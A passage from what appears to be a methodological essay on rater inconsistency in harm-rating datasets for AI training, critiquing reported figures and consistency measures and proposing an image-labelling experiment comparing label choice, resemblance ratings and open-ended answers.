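| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across all three pairs, 16.7 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this to the wording, but the app results look more like unsteady rating than a wording effect. More than a fifth of the raters changed their app score a lot, yet the average moved by only 1.1 points, so the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. Only the reactor pair shows a clear shift towards one version. Nobody rated an identical request twice in these data, so there is no baseline for how much scores vary when the wording stays the same.

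The paired requests may not be equivalent. One request about the app specified "without exploiting them", while the other asked for "detailed steps". A careful rater could find the second more worrying. Only one researcher judged whether the pairs matched. In a follow-up survey of 15 people, one of two reworded pairs produced a statistically significant shift, which is too little evidence to settle the matter.

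### The 18.6 per cent of flipped labels

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgement of harm for 18.6 per cent of the requests, but in their detailed results the figure is 11.3 per cent. They repeatedly drew five raters at a time and counted a request as harmful if most of the five rated it above the midpoint. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the result for 17 of the 150 requests, and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. The published figure seems to combine both comparisons, since the two numbers add up to 28, or 18.7 per cent.

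Even 11.3 per cent may overstate the effect of inconsistency. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests, where a small change in who votes can reverse the majority. Removing a random half of the raters would show how many reversals happen anyway.

A more basic problem is that the measure of inconsistency can classify a perfectly consistent rater as inconsistent. For each rater, it divides the variance of their scores within a topic, such as privacy, by the variance expected in a random set of their scores. A ratio near 1 counts as a sign of weak or missing preferences, but someone who judged each request purely by its severity, regardless of topic, could also get a ratio near 1. The half of raters scored as less consistent gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so filtering them out would make the labels stricter but not necessarily more accurate. Ghafouri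 and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and say it is unknown whether doing so would help.

Their practical advice doesn't depend on that result. They describe three levels of checking:

| Level | What it adds | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Repeat 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items | 5 to 10% |
| Targeted | Also write a second wording for 10 to 15 per cent of items | 15 to 25% |
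| Research | Retest after one or two weeks, show each rater both wordings, compare groups and interview raters | 50% or more |

In their example, repeating 500 of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They say that measuring one person's consistency takes at least 15 to 20 repeated items. At a repeat rate of 5 per cent, a rater who labels 2,000 items gets 100 repeats, but one who labels 50 gets two or three. When tasks are as short as Kern and colleagues', the light check could therefore estimate the consistency of a whole version but not of each person.

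To test a particular wording effect, researchers can show two wordings to different raters, as in a split-ballot experiment. The wordings should mean the same thing, because a difference in meaning would look like inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues rightly reject "accurate" and "accurate and complete" as a pair, since the longer phrase adds a criterion. They accept "harmful" and "dangerous", which seems doubtful because an insulting message can be harmful without being dangerous.

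### An experiment with three kinds of question

None of these studies trains models on label choice, resemblance judgements and open-ended labels for the same items. An experiment could do this with photographs of huskies, malamutes and wolves, using four randomly assigned groups of raters:

| Group | Question | Number stored for "husky" |
|---|---|---|
| Label choice | "Is this a husky, a malamute or a wolf?" | Share who chose "husky" |
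| Label choice, new raters | The same | The same |
| Resemblance | "How much does this look like a husky?", with other raters asked about each of the other animals | Average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
| Open-ended | "What is this?" | Share whose words a coder counts as "husky" |

The set should include typical animals, huskies that look unusually unlike wolves, blurred pictures and some foxes. No label on the list fits a fox, so raters in the label-choice groups have to call it something else, while the other raters can give it low ratings or write "fox". A model trained on label choices should therefore give foxes higher scores for the listed animals than the other models do. It should also give a higher husky score to a husky that looks unlike a wolf than to a typical one, while a model trained on resemblance should do the opposite.

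All the models should have the same architecture and a separate output for each animal. Softmax would suit the label choices, but it would distort the resemblance ratings by forcing them to add up to one. The researcher would also have to decide what counts as an equal amount of data, because it takes three resemblance ratings to cover the same animals as one label choice. Matching the groups by total working time seems fairest, with a second comparison matched by the number of answers.

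A rating of 0.6 and a 60 per cent share of choices don't mean the same thing, so the researcher can't use ordinary accuracy to compare models across the training and test versions. The researcher could instead rank the test photographs by each model's score for "husky" and measure how well that order matches the order from each group's answers. A home advantage, meaning a closer match with the group whose wording the model was trained on, would count as a wording effect only if it clearly exceeded the advantage found between the two identical label-choice groups. As with faces, the researcher should code the free answers with more than one scheme.

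No published experiment seems to have done all this, although one could have gone unnoticed. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) used a related method, in which 480 people answered yes or no to each class separately, with about six people per image. The researchers chose this form over rating scales and over ticking every label that applies because it encourages people to consider each label on its own. Adding this form as a fifth group would show whether yes-or-no answers produce a model closer to the one trained on label choices or the one trained on resemblance.
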